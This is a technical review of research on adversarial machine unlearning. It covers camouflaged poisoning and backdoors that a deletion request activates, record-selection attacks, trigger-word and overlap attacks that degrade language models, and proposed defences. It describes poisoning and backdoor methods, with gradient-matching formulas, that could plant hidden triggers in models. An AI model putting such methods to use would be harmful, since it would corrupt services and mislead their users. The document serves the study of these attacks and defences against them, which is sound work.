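An attacker who has prepared nothing can still choose which genuine records to withdraw. When Huang and colleagues searched at random for harmful sets of ten images, the worst set raised the error on the retained data to 30.9% under gradient ascent. This attack works best with small sets, probably because of averaging. Their program takes a single ascent step for any set of fewer than 128 images. If it uses the average gradient, as such programs usually do, the averages of ten images vary about three times as much as the averages of 100, so a random search finds more extreme ones. Results from ordinary requests fit this explanation, since test accuracy after unlearning varied by 3.92 percentage points between sets of ten but by only 0.17 points between sets of 100.

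Huang and colleagues repeated the search with full retraining, using 500 random selections for each set size, and found the opposite pattern, with models becoming slightly more vulnerable as the forget set grew. A larger deletion leaves less data to learn from, so some selections can reduce accuracy more easily.

Even this slight effect could be partly due to chance. Because training is partly random, the worst of 500 retrained models would be worse than average even if the choice of records made no difference. If the error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the worst of 500 would typically be about 0.3 points above the average. Retraining several times, without again picking the worst model, would show how much of the effect is real.

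A random search can miss far more harmful selections. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten images from 50,000, and an attacker would not choose at random. Someone who controlled all 5,000 airplane images in CIFAR-10 could withdraw them all. The retrained model would never learn the class, so a model with 90% accuracy would lose about 9 points. But this attack requires control of a tenth of the dataset, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent can fail on a request for ten images.

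### Poisoned records and the records that mask them

Camouflaged poisoning needs much less data. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas et al., 2022) describes an attacker who contributes two groups of altered images. The poison images train the model to misclassify one specific image, and the camouflage images cancel that effect until the attacker asks the service to delete them. The service then retrains on data that still includes the poison.

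The averaging model from earlier sections shows why correct unlearning doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose the honest records are 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 6. An attacker adds 12 as poison and 0 as camouflage, which leaves the average at 6. When the service deletes the 0 at the attacker's request and retrains, it correctly computes the average of the remaining records, which rises to 7.5 because the poison remains.

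The attack changes the model's answer for a single target image. Di and colleagues imagine a social network that uses a classifier to block offensive pictures. An attacker could set up the model in advance to accept one damaging picture of a politician, then trigger the change with a deletion request just before an election. Ordinary poisoning gives the attacker little control over when the attack takes effect.

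### How the two groups cancel

Di and colleagues make both groups by adapting a poisoning method called gradient matching. In one experiment, the target was a picture of a deer that the attacker wanted the model to call a bird. The attacker alters real bird pictures until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the target with the label "bird". Training on these pictures also moves the model towards calling the target a bird.

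The attacker makes the camouflage from deer pictures in the same way, but uses the target's correct label. If x* is the target, y* is its correct label and Δ_j is the alteration to deer picture x_j with label y_j, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x*, y*, θ), Σ_j ∇ℓ(x_j + Δ_j, y_j, θ))

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, so the expression is 0 for a perfect match. The parameters θ come from a model that the attacker trained on the clean and poison images together. No pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and every image keeps its correct label. The method can fail because the gradients match only at this one setting of θ, and training passes through many others.

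A simpler design adds a second copy of each poison image with the opposite label. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1 and the loss −y f(x), where f(x) is the model's output, the losses on the two copies cancel exactly for every model. But the wrong labels are conspicuous, and a service could remove every image that appears with both labels. The design is also less reliable with other losses. On a support vector machine that separated animals from machines, the attack succeeded in 40% to 50% of trials with flipped labels and in 70% with gradient matching, which used twice as many camouflage images.

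### How often the attack succeeded

Di and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage sets of about 300 images each. They carried out the deletion by retraining from scratch. They calculated camouflage rates only from the trials in which the poison worked, so the table below converts the results to numbers of trials.

| Network | Poison worked (of 5 trials) | Camouflage also hid it (of 5 trials) |
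|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-11 | 5 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 1 |

The complete attack worked in 14 of 30 trials. The two deepest ResNets and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, seem harder to attack, but the differences between networks are uncertain because each had five trials.

Measuring accuracy on held-out images would not reveal the damage. The ResNet-18 was 82.13% accurate when trained on clean data, 81.80% with both groups of images, and 81.88% after the deletion. A service could detect the change only by testing the model on the target image, which it has no reason to do.

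The attacker has to balance the numbers of poison and camouflage images. When poison images equalled 1% of the clean data, an equal number of camouflage images hid 80% of the successful poisonings, but half as many hid only 40%. Increasing the poison to 1.5% without adding camouflage images reduced the share hidden to 20%. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the complete attack worked in roughly 20% to 40% of trials. It also required altering about 13% of the training images, and accuracy fluctuated by up to 7 points, which might alert the service.

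The attacker also needs to know more than in the condensed-image attack. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the network's design and can compute gradients on a trained model, for example by having the training data. Di and colleagues report that the images also work on networks other than the one used to make them, and that the attack still works if the service doesn't collect some of them.

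They argue that even a 20% success rate is dangerous because an attacker can prepare the attack ten times, with about a 90% chance that at least one version works, and then use that version. But this is the chance of success on the attacker's own copy of the model. Training is partly random, so a version that worked there may still fail when the service retrains.

### Why deleting more accurately does not help

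An unlearning method that closely imitates retraining will also reproduce the poisoned model. Di and colleagues confirmed that the attack works against amnesiac unlearning and expect it to work against any method with a proven guarantee. The service has to find the poison, and finding only part of it may not be enough. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) studied services that had identified only some of the poisoned records behind a backdoor. Retraining without the identified records repaired 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the same trigger from the undiscovered records. A method designed to remove the trigger from the existing model repaired 93.72%.

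A service could also check what else the requester contributed. If one account supplied both the poison and the camouflage, deleting everything from that account would remove both. A request that covers only some of an account's images would be a reason to examine the others. The attacker could avoid this check by using two accounts.

### Backdoors that a deletion request activates

Later attacks use the same idea to hide a backdoor, which affects any image that carries the trigger. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) removes the need for access to the service's model. The attacker collects public data for a similar task, trains a substitute network and uses influence functions to make the camouflage. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had contributed 400 backdoor images asked the service to delete 200 camouflage images. Afterwards, the model assigned every image with the trigger to the attacker's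 chosen class and was still 93.26% accurate on ordinary images. Huang, Mao and Zhong designed the attack for both exact and approximate unlearning, including full retraining and SISA.

They also address services that keep training on new data, which can gradually erase a backdoor. Activating the backdoor only when it is needed leaves less time for this to happen. In their tests, the activated backdoor lasted about four times as long as a conventional one. *ReVeil* (2025) likewise lets the attacker make both groups of images without access to the service's model.

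*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes UNCLEAN, an attack that uses no camouflage images. The attacker adds a faint trigger to some images of a target class and some images of other classes, all with correct labels. Because the trigger appears with several labels, the model links it only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the service to unlearn clean images from the other classes. This weakens the trigger's links to those classes but leaves its link to the target class.

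Before unlearning, the trigger steered 28.3% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class. Afterwards, the rate depended on the unlearning method:

| Unlearning method | What it does | Trigger success (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Bad Teacher | Trains the model partly to imitate a deliberately incompetent one | 78.2 |
| Fisher forgetting | Adds noise to the parameters | 92.7 |
| Boundary unlearning | Shifts the decision boundary | 88.5 |
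| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 78.6 |
| Random relabelling | Trains on wrong labels for the forget set | 78.6 |

Arazzi and colleagues did not test retraining, and its effect would depend on which files the service removed. They describe the forget set as clean versions of images that carried the trigger in training. If the clean versions were also in the training data, the request would pass a hash check. But the service would still retrain on the images with the trigger and their competing labels, so the backdoor would probably stay weak. If only the versions with the trigger were in the training data, the clean uploads would fail the check.

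Using the uploads to search for the stored originals protects a service against Hu and colleagues' altered copies, but it could cause retraining to activate the backdoor. The service would find the non-target images with the trigger and delete them, leaving the trigger mainly on images of the target class. In Arazzi and colleagues' tests, training with fewer triggered images from other classes made the backdoor stronger before any unlearning.

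### Full retraining against random and chosen deletions

Camouflaged poisoning requires preparation before training, but Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, study what an attacker can do with deletion requests alone. They classify attackers by how many records they can delete, what share of the training set they can choose from, and what they know.

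An attacker may know nothing about the system, see its answers for records the attacker chooses, or see its parameters. Attackers also differ in what they know about the training data. A "blind" attacker knows none of it, others know some or all of the records, and the most powerful can add their own. Di and colleagues' attacker ranks near the top in both access to the system and knowledge of the training data.

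To test the blind attacker, Jasiorski and colleagues randomly deleted 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. The fully retrained models lost almost no accuracy, even at 30%. The networks for CIFAR-10 and AFHQ had been pretrained on other data, which probably helped preserve their accuracy.

SISA, which retrains only the affected shards, started with accuracy less than 0.7 points below that of the ordinary models, but its accuracy fell steadily as the deletions grew. With three shards, each CIFAR-10 model was trained on about 16,700 images at first and 11,700 after a 30% deletion. SISA is an exact unlearning method, so exact unlearning alone does not make a service robust to large deletions.

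They then tried two targeted requests on an MNIST model trained on 70% of the data. One request was to delete 25 images of the digit 7, and the other was to delete the 25 images with the worst logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. An attacker who can see the model's output could make a similar selection. The model was 99.02% accurate beforehand, and the table shows its accuracy after each deletion, in per cent.

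| Images deleted | Full retraining | Fisher forgetting | Influence unlearning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 sevens | 98.87 | 84.36 | 90.16 |
| 25 with the worst logits | 98.72 | 78.19 | 11.71 |

Retraining stopped this attack almost completely. Erasing the chosen images lowered the retrained model's accuracy by only 0.15 points more than erasing the sevens did, a difference that could easily be random variation. With influence unlearning, the same choice of images reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing. Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning resists blind attackers well, but that its resistance to stronger ones is hard to assess.

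The approximate results may reflect the implementation more than the attack. Influence unlearning is a form of second-order update, but the paper's formula has the wrong sign and doesn't divide by the number of records. In the earlier example with the records 2, 4 and 12, that formula would move the estimate from 6 to 12, the value of the deleted record, instead of towards 3. This could be a misprint, but other results were unstable too. In the random-deletion tests on CIFAR-10, influence unlearning left accuracy between 16% and 94%, depending on the settings. Fisher forgetting reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 10% after a 5% deletion, although Arazzi and colleagues used a method of the same name with almost no loss of accuracy on the retained data.

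### Replacing deleted records with similar ones

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair they call healing. The service keeps some records out of training as spares. When someone deletes a record, the service trains the model on the most similar spare. They tried several similarity measures, some based on pixels and others on the network's features. A stricter version finds a "twin" in advance for each record likely to be deleted.

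In the experiments, the service set aside 30% of the data as spares, unlearned 25 images with an approximate method, and then trained the model further on the retained data, with or without similar spares. On CIFAR-10, the further training raised accuracy from 66.76% to 91.41% after Fisher forgetting and from 80.33% to 91.21% after influence unlearning. Full retraining gave 90.97%.

Most of this recovery must come from further training on the retained data. The 91.21% result involved no spares, and 25 spares are less than 0.1% of the roughly 35,000 images in the training set. After the longer of two training periods, adding spares gave the best result in four of six cases. But the researchers tried four ways of choosing spares and reported the best, which would make spares look helpful even if they had no effect.

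A comparison with randomly chosen spares is more informative. It used the MNIST models that had unlearned the 25 images with the worst logits. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and the third column gives the best result from any similarity measure.

| Unlearning method | Further training | Similar spares | Random spares |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fisher forgetting | 1 epoch | 98.71 | 98.40 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5 epochs | 98.90 | 98.49 |
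| Influence unlearning | 1 epoch | 74.73 | 65.70 |
| Influence unlearning | 5 epochs | 87.73 | 92.65 |

Similar spares did better than random ones in three of the four comparisons, but almost 5 points worse in the last. The least successful similarity measure did worse than random choice in two of the four. These results do not establish that similarity matters.

These experiments also don't support the claim that healing is especially effective for exact unlearning, because every healing test began with an approximately unlearned model. Healing would also have little to restore after retraining, since the retrained models lost no more than about half a point. It might be more useful after a large withdrawal, such as the loss of a whole class, if the service had enough spare examples of that class. Against camouflaged poisoning, replacing a camouflage image with an ordinary deer picture might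 not help, because the ordinary picture would lack the alterations that cancelled the poison.

Keeping spare data can also reduce accuracy before anyone asks for a deletion. The CIFAR-10 model was 95.27% accurate when trained on all the data, but 91.51% accurate in the healing experiment, where it was trained on only 70% of the data. The size of this loss is unclear, because the two experiments may have used different test images and retraining after a random 30% deletion had barely reduced accuracy.

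Healing can defeat the purpose of a deletion, depending on the spare. A service may add new data to its model, so someone who withdraws a picture of a cat has little reason to object if the service trains on another person's cat picture. But if the record is a photograph of a face, the most similar spare may show the same person, and the model would then retain the information the requester wanted removed.

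Healing also fails the definition of unlearning, even when the spare belongs to someone else, because the service uses the deleted record to choose the replacement. Suppose the records are again 2, 4 and 12, and the service replaces the 12 with a spare of 11. The average becomes 5.67, close to the original 6 and far from the 3 that retraining on 2 and 4 would give. Anyone who knows the retained records could infer that the deleted one was large. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe healing as suited to cases where the unlearning is only apparent and serves to meet formal requirements.

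A service could avoid this problem by retraining on the retained data plus spare records chosen at random, without reference to the deleted ones. The model would then contain no trace of the deleted records, and the added data could still make up for some of the lost accuracy.

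## Deletion requests to language models

Someone who wants an image classifier to forget a photograph can usually upload the photograph, but someone who wants a language model to forget them seldom has the original training text. They can see what a chatbot writes about them without knowing which web pages or books the facts came from, so they describe the facts in their own words. The provider then unlearns text that may never have been in the training data. Comparing the text with stored records does little to identify malicious requests, because an honest request may not match any record either.

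Full retraining is rarely practical for language models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, consider even SISA training to require too much computation for modern language models. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model on the forget set with a reversed or altered loss, so whoever writes the forget set influences the update.

Researchers usually measure the effects on benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on this material and then make it unlearn some of it. RWKU tests a model's knowledge of real famous people. In the experiments below, researchers attacked open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which they ran themselves. None of them attacked a commercial service.

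### Tying ordinary words to forgetting

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its training loss on a text x is

ℓ(x, θ) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Gradient ascent raises this loss, so it makes every token in the forget set less likely in its context.

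Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, illustrate the problem with a sentence about the birth year of the author of an invented book, "Watermelon on the Moon". Ideally, unlearning the sentence would change the model's behaviour only when someone mentions the book. But the loss also covers predicting "Watermelon" from only "The author of", so the update changes how the model responds to those three ordinary words.

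Earlier studies found that unlearned models tend to recognise the forgotten text and respond with "I don't know" or an invented answer, even when only part of a prompt concerns that text. For example, a model that has unlearned a book may fail to answer a prompt that asks who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, although it could still answer the question about the tower separately. If an attacker can make the model respond this way to a common word, people who use that word will get bad answers to unrelated questions.

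The attacker does this by adding the word to the forget set. For TOFU, Ren and colleagues rewrote about a third of the questions with short templates such as "Could you please tell me". For RWKU, which uses plain sentences, they put "Then" at the start. The added words made up only 2.13% of the tokens for TOFU and 1.12% for RWKU.

They tested LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion, using descent-ascent, which Mavrothalassitis and colleagues had tested on images, and two other unlearning methods:

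- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent that limits how far the model can move from its original state. Here the service also trained on retained data.
- The "I don't know" method trains the model to give that kind of reply to the forgotten questions, again with training on retained data.

The scores below use ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply in the right order. If the answer is "born in Paris in 1950" and the model writes "born in Rome in 1950", the score is 0.8. Each figure is the average score on questions about retained fictitious authors, real authors and world facts, after a request to forget 10% of TOFU. The last column gives scores with the remedy that Ren and colleagues propose.

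| Model and method | "Please", ordinary request | "Please", attack | No "please", attack | "Please", attack with remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA, descent-ascent | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.752 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.574 | 0.596 |
| Mistral, descent-ascent | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.378 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.584 | 0.198 |
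| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.515 | 0.373 |

The attack cut scores on questions containing "please" by 56% to 98% and hardly affected scores on other questions. A provider that tested the new model only on questions without the word would notice nothing unusual. To catch the attack, the provider would have to repeat its test questions with many common words and phrases added, because it wouldn't know which one the attacker chose.

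The damage varied between runs and with the size of the request. With descent-ascent on LLaMA, the score averaged 0.160 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.188, so the attack must have been much less harmful in some runs than in others. Requests to forget 5% of the data did less damage than larger ones. With NPO on LLaMA, a 5% request lowered the score from 0.741 to 0.552. Ren and colleagues suspect that the larger requests did more harm because they involved more unlearning steps.

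On RWKU, where the model had to forget a real celebrity, the attack reduced the score on triggered questions by 15% to 31% for LLaMA and 27% to 51% for Mistral. RWKU is probably a better guide to real requests, since the models had learned about these celebrities in their original training.

The added words, like Hu and colleagues' altered images, would have no effect if the service used its stored originals for retraining or unlearning. But here the service would also have to identify which records the user meant.

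### Teaching the model where to stop

The remedy adds a third term to the unlearning loss. The service joins a question x_f from the forget set to a question x_r from the retained data, and trains the model to give the correct answer y to the retained one:

L_total = L_unlearn + η ℓ(y | x_f + x_r, θ)

Here x_f + x_r is the combined prompt and η sets the weight of the new term. In the earlier example, the model would have to give the Eiffel Tower's location even though the prompt also mentions the forgotten book. If the attacker has put "please" in the forget set, the combined prompts contain it too, so the model learns to answer normally when the word appears, and the service doesn't have to identify which word the attacker chose.

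On LLaMA, the remedy restored the scores to at least the level of an ordinary deletion. On Mistral, it recovered less than half of the lost score under descent-ascent and NPO. Mistral's score on questions without "please" also fell from 0.584 to 0.438 with NPO. With descent-ascent on LLaMA, the score on the material to be forgotten rose from 0.008 to 0.199, meaning the model retained more of it. The weight η ranged from 2 to 40 depending on the model, method and dataset, and a service provider might not know the right value in advance.

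Ren and colleagues also tried two existing defences against data poisoning. Discarding the forget-set examples with the highest loss left LLaMA's average score on triggered questions at only 0.336, because the templates are ordinary English. Training the unlearned model further on clean data raised that score to 0.537, but also raised the score on forgotten material to 0.343. With the remedy, the model scored 0.671 on triggered questions and 0.161 on forgotten material.

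### Asking the model to forget what it never learned

An honest person can also submit facts that the model hasn't learned. They might list their birthplace, employer and home address when the model has learned only the employer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied such mistaken requests with 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, they trained the model on ten question-and-answer pairs and withheld others. They then ran gradient ascent on two kinds of request, one with five of the trained pairs and the other with the same five plus five of the withheld pairs.

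The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Questions | Before | Request for known facts only | Request with unknown facts added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts barely improved forgetting of the known ones, but it considerably lowered the model's confidence in facts about other authors. It had a smaller effect on the model's written answers about those authors, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.991 to 0.640 with the accurate request and to 0.609 with the mistaken one. Most of the damage to those answers therefore came from gradient ascent itself rather than from the user's mistake about what the model remembered.

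Kim and colleagues explain the extra damage with the gradients. Let g_K, g_N and g_R be the average gradients on the known facts, the unknown facts and the retained data. When the request contains equal numbers of known and unknown facts, one small ascent step changes the retained loss by about

τ (½ g_K · g_R + ½ g_N · g_R)

In their measurements, the second product was much larger than the first. They reason that an update on known facts can act on something specific the model has memorised, while an update on unknown facts has no such target and disturbs knowledge the model uses for many subjects.

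Huang and colleagues' image classifier also lost accuracy when it unlearned pictures it had never trained on. That attack was deliberate, but Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that part of the harm can occur without malicious intent.

The middle row of the table shows a different problem for honest users. After the accurate request, the model's confidence in the facts the user left out fell about as much as its confidence in facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting some facts about a person did not specifically make the model forget the rest. The model may therefore still be able to reveal a fact that a user omits from their request, and users who list everything about themselves to avoid this are likely to include facts the model never knew.

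### Choosing genuine records from a reasoning model's training data

In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who requests deletion of unaltered training records. The targets are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer. The attacker wants the model to answer certain questions wrongly and give reasoning that appears to support the wrong answers. In one example, a model correctly judged a film review to be negative before the attack, but afterwards called it positive and cited the word "superior" as evidence.

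Chen and colleagues call this an "exact unlearning attack", but the term is misleading because they use "exact" to mean that the forget set consists of unaltered training records. The service in their experiments unlearns these records with gradient ascent or another approximate method. They did not test retraining, so their results don't show that the attack would work against exact unlearning in the usual sense.

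To choose the records, the attacker writes a wrong answer and a matching line of reasoning for each target question. Let T be the total log-probability that the model gives to these false responses. The attacker calculates the gradient of T and scores each training record z_i by

score_i = ∇T · ∇ℓ(z_i, θ)

A gradient-ascent step on a record with a positive score makes the false responses more likely. If ∇T is (2, 1), records with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) have scores of 2, 1 and −1, so the attacker would choose the first two. The attacker can rank the records this way without testing combinations of them. This method is a simplified form of the gradient matching in Di and colleagues' camouflage attack.

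Long explanations make the attack harder because a false response may contain hundreds of tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the review is positive or negative. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term to T that rewards words associated with the false conclusion, such as "exciting" and "excellent", and penalises words associated with the true one.

The experiments tested two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The deletion requests covered 1% to 5% of the training data. An attack counted as successful only if the final answer was wrong and another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the reasoning as consistent with that answer. Deleting the chosen records had a higher success rate than deleting random ones in every trial. The largest reported advantage was a threefold higher success rate, in a variant where the attacker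 adds 20 tokens to each record. There were only 20 target questions, so one question changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

The clearest result for unaltered records came from ordinary language models on TOFU. Unlearning the chosen records with RMU, a method that works on a model's internal representations, removed nearly all of Mistral 7B's ROUGE-L score on the targeted questions, while unlearning random records removed about 38%. In the image experiments, too, the choice of genuine records greatly affected the damage from approximate unlearning.

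The attack requires a lot from a real user, who would need the right to delete up to 5% of the fine-tuning data and access to the model's parameters to calculate the scores. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker without access to the parameters, who used a substitute model and a collection of Twitter messages. But in that test the service unlearned the attacker's Twitter messages, even though the target model had been trained on film reviews. A service that could check requests against its training data would reject such requests. Chen and colleagues scaled the transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 relative to the best result, so they are not success rates.

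### Damaging a subject the request never names

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the names of subjects the attacker is allowed to remove, so an attacker may not need training records or even a written forget set. To damage a model's knowledge of Nintendo, for example, the attacker asks the provider to delete other subjects whose internal representations overlap with Nintendo's.

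Such overlap can arise because a network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so it can't give each one a separate direction. Suppose the model represents the target by the direction (1, 0) and a removable subject by (0.9, 0.44). Removing everything along the second direction would shrink the target's representation to less than half its original length, although the provider only meant to remove the other subject.

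To find overlapping subjects, the attacker puts each name into the same set of questions and reads the model's internal activations at the name in each layer. The attacker then whitens these activations and calculates the cosine similarity between every target and every removable subject. A pair counts as overlapping if the similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker discards weak links and any subject that overlaps with almost everything, then requests deletion of the best remaining matches.

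Li, Zhu and colleagues drew 100,000 removable subjects from Wikidata, a public database. The targets came from collections of general facts, medical terms and names of demographic groups. They ran gradient ascent and NPO on LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Another language model scored the answers about each subject from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fall for targets, chosen request | Fall for unrelated subjects, chosen request | Fall for targets, random request of equal size |
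|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA | 0.325 to 0.569 | 0.043 to 0.172 | 0.005 to 0.067 |
| Qwen | 0.145 to 0.358 | 0.050 to 0.087 | 0.043 to 0.085 |

The damaged models often wrote fluent nonsense. One described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film and "child" as software for building websites. A provider that checked only whether the model had forgotten the requested subjects would consider the deletion successful.

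The attack also worked without access to the target model's parameters, if the attacker had a related model. Deleting subjects chosen with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the targets' scores on the 7-billion-parameter target model by 0.090 to 0.168. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack was sometimes slightly stronger than with direct access. All the substitute models came from the same family as the target model, and an attacker targeting a closed commercial model might not have one from its family.

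The comparison with random requests shows that the choice of subjects matters, but it does not show that overlap explains all the damage. Li, Zhu and colleagues matched the requests by size but not by how thoroughly the model forgot them. The measured overlap also depended heavily on the wording. In one set of pairs, the similarity was 0.9996 when the model read only the names, but it averaged 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The method may therefore be detecting similarities in how the model processes isolated names as well as overlap in what it knows about them.

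Weaker unlearning did less harm but also removed less of the knowledge requested for deletion. On one set of targets, a single pass of gradient ascent lowered the target score by 0.066 and the score for the requested subjects by 0.033. Eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800.

The proposed defence tries to repair the targets without reviving the deleted subjects. The provider keeps a list of subjects it wants to protect and checks which of them overlap with each request. After unlearning, it retrains the model on those subjects, but removes the part of each update that would also restore the deleted knowledge. If g_P is the gradient for the protected subjects and g_D the gradient for the deleted ones, it replaces g_P with

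g_P − max(0, g_P · g_D / ‖g_D‖²) g_D

For example, if g_P is (3, 4) and g_D is (1, 0), the provider uses only (0, 4). It also adds a term that pushes the two groups' representations apart.

For demographic groups on LLaMA, the defence raised the target score after gradient ascent from 0.281 to 0.781, while the score for the deleted subjects rose only from 0.382 to 0.460. For general facts with NPO, it raised the score for the deleted subjects from 0.294 to 0.585. Those subjects had scored 0.830 before any deletion, so the defence reversed more than half the effect of a deletion the provider had agreed to carry out.

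### Wearing a model down with many requests

Deletion requests that are harmless individually can badly degrade a model if the provider processes them one after another, applying each to the model left by the previous one. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to process 100 deletion requests in sequence on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Within the first 25 requests, accuracy fell rapidly on the retained data as well as the forgotten data. Removing the data in one operation had little effect on the retained data. The researchers point out that an attacker could exploit this by flooding a service with requests.

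One cause of the degradation is that different people's requests contain many of the same words, and each update makes those words less likely. If every request halved the model's probability of writing "address" in a certain context, ten requests would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value. Other causes are unstable updates and a gradual drift of the parameters from their original values.

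Their method, FIT, addresses these causes in three steps:

1. It splits each new request into short passages and compares them with earlier requests. If a passage is very similar to an earlier one, the program tests how much removing it would change the model's loss on the request. It skips the passage only if the change is small. This helps it keep "My name is Bob" even after someone else has submitted "My name is Alice".
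2. It estimates how strongly the model relies on the remaining text from the size of the loss gradient with respect to the text's embedding. It then chooses an aggressive unlearning method for text with little influence and a cautious one for text with a lot.
3. It masks each layer of the network in turn to find the ones that matter most for the request, and updates only a fixed percentage of them.

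Xu and colleagues tested FIT on five models with up to 14 billion parameters and up to 300 successive requests, whereas earlier work on language models had typically used fewer than ten. The forget sets contained synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful material written by GPT-4o. On Llama-3, FIT scored up to 0.09 higher on forgetting and 0.08 higher on retained ability than two earlier methods for sequential requests, on scales from 0 to 1. These gains are moderate, but the models treated with FIT also still performed well on general mathematics and knowledge tests after hundreds of requests.

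An attacker could make the filter less useful by writing every request differently. Treating influential text cautiously is also a tradeoff, because a model may have memorised that text most strongly, and the text's owner may have the best reason to want it deleted.

### Letting the service write the forget set

A provider could avoid several of these problems by not accepting a forget set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Anchors to Supervision* that the user submit only a name or a short description, such as "Taylor Swift is a renowned American singer-songwriter." The provider then queries its model to find out what to delete. The attacker can no longer add "please" to the forget set, and an honest user doesn't have to guess what the model has learned or upload sensitive details.

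MAGE asks the model about the person many times and records which names, works and events recur. If a song appears in eight of ten replies, it has a strength of 0.8. MAGE discards items below a threshold, assuming that the model made them up or learned them only weakly. It then asks about the person again in connection with each remaining item and builds a network of associations. From this network it writes questions whose answer is the person's name, and makes the model unlearn the answers. It also writes questions about related people, which the service uses to protect the model's knowledge of them.

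Kim and colleagues take a similar approach. Their program breaks the model's replies into short factual statements, asks follow-up questions, and keeps the statements that the model repeats consistently. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't show which document the model learned a statement from, or whether the statement is true. Deleting false statements may help someone whom a chatbot regularly describes falsely.

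The main drawback is collateral damage. The table compares forget sets from MAGE with those from two other methods, which drew on outside sources. All results use NPO on RWKU. Lower scores are better in the first column, and higher scores are better in the others. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Forget set | Target person | Related subjects | TriviaQA | MMLU |
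|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.424 |
| RWKU's own | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 | 0.398 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.412 |

MAGE cut the score for the target person by about half, but it also cut the score for related subjects by 41% and the TriviaQA score by 59%. Li, Zhang and colleagues say the model's overall usefulness was preserved, which fits the MMLU result but not the TriviaQA one. With gradient ascent, the TriviaQA score fell by 27% and the score for the target person by only 21%. ELUDe's results were similar, so the damage probably comes from unlearning a person thoroughly rather than from letting the service write the questions.

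The user also loses control over what the service deletes. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their home address may not want information about their published work removed, but these methods try to remove everything about a person from the model. They can also miss facts that come up only in response to an unusual question. Because the user no longer supplies the text, the service has to decide whether its own questions covered enough.

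A short description is easier to check than a long document, since the provider can ask whether the requester has the right to remove the subject it describes. But this check would not stop the attack by Li, Zhu and colleagues, in which the attacker is entitled to remove every name.
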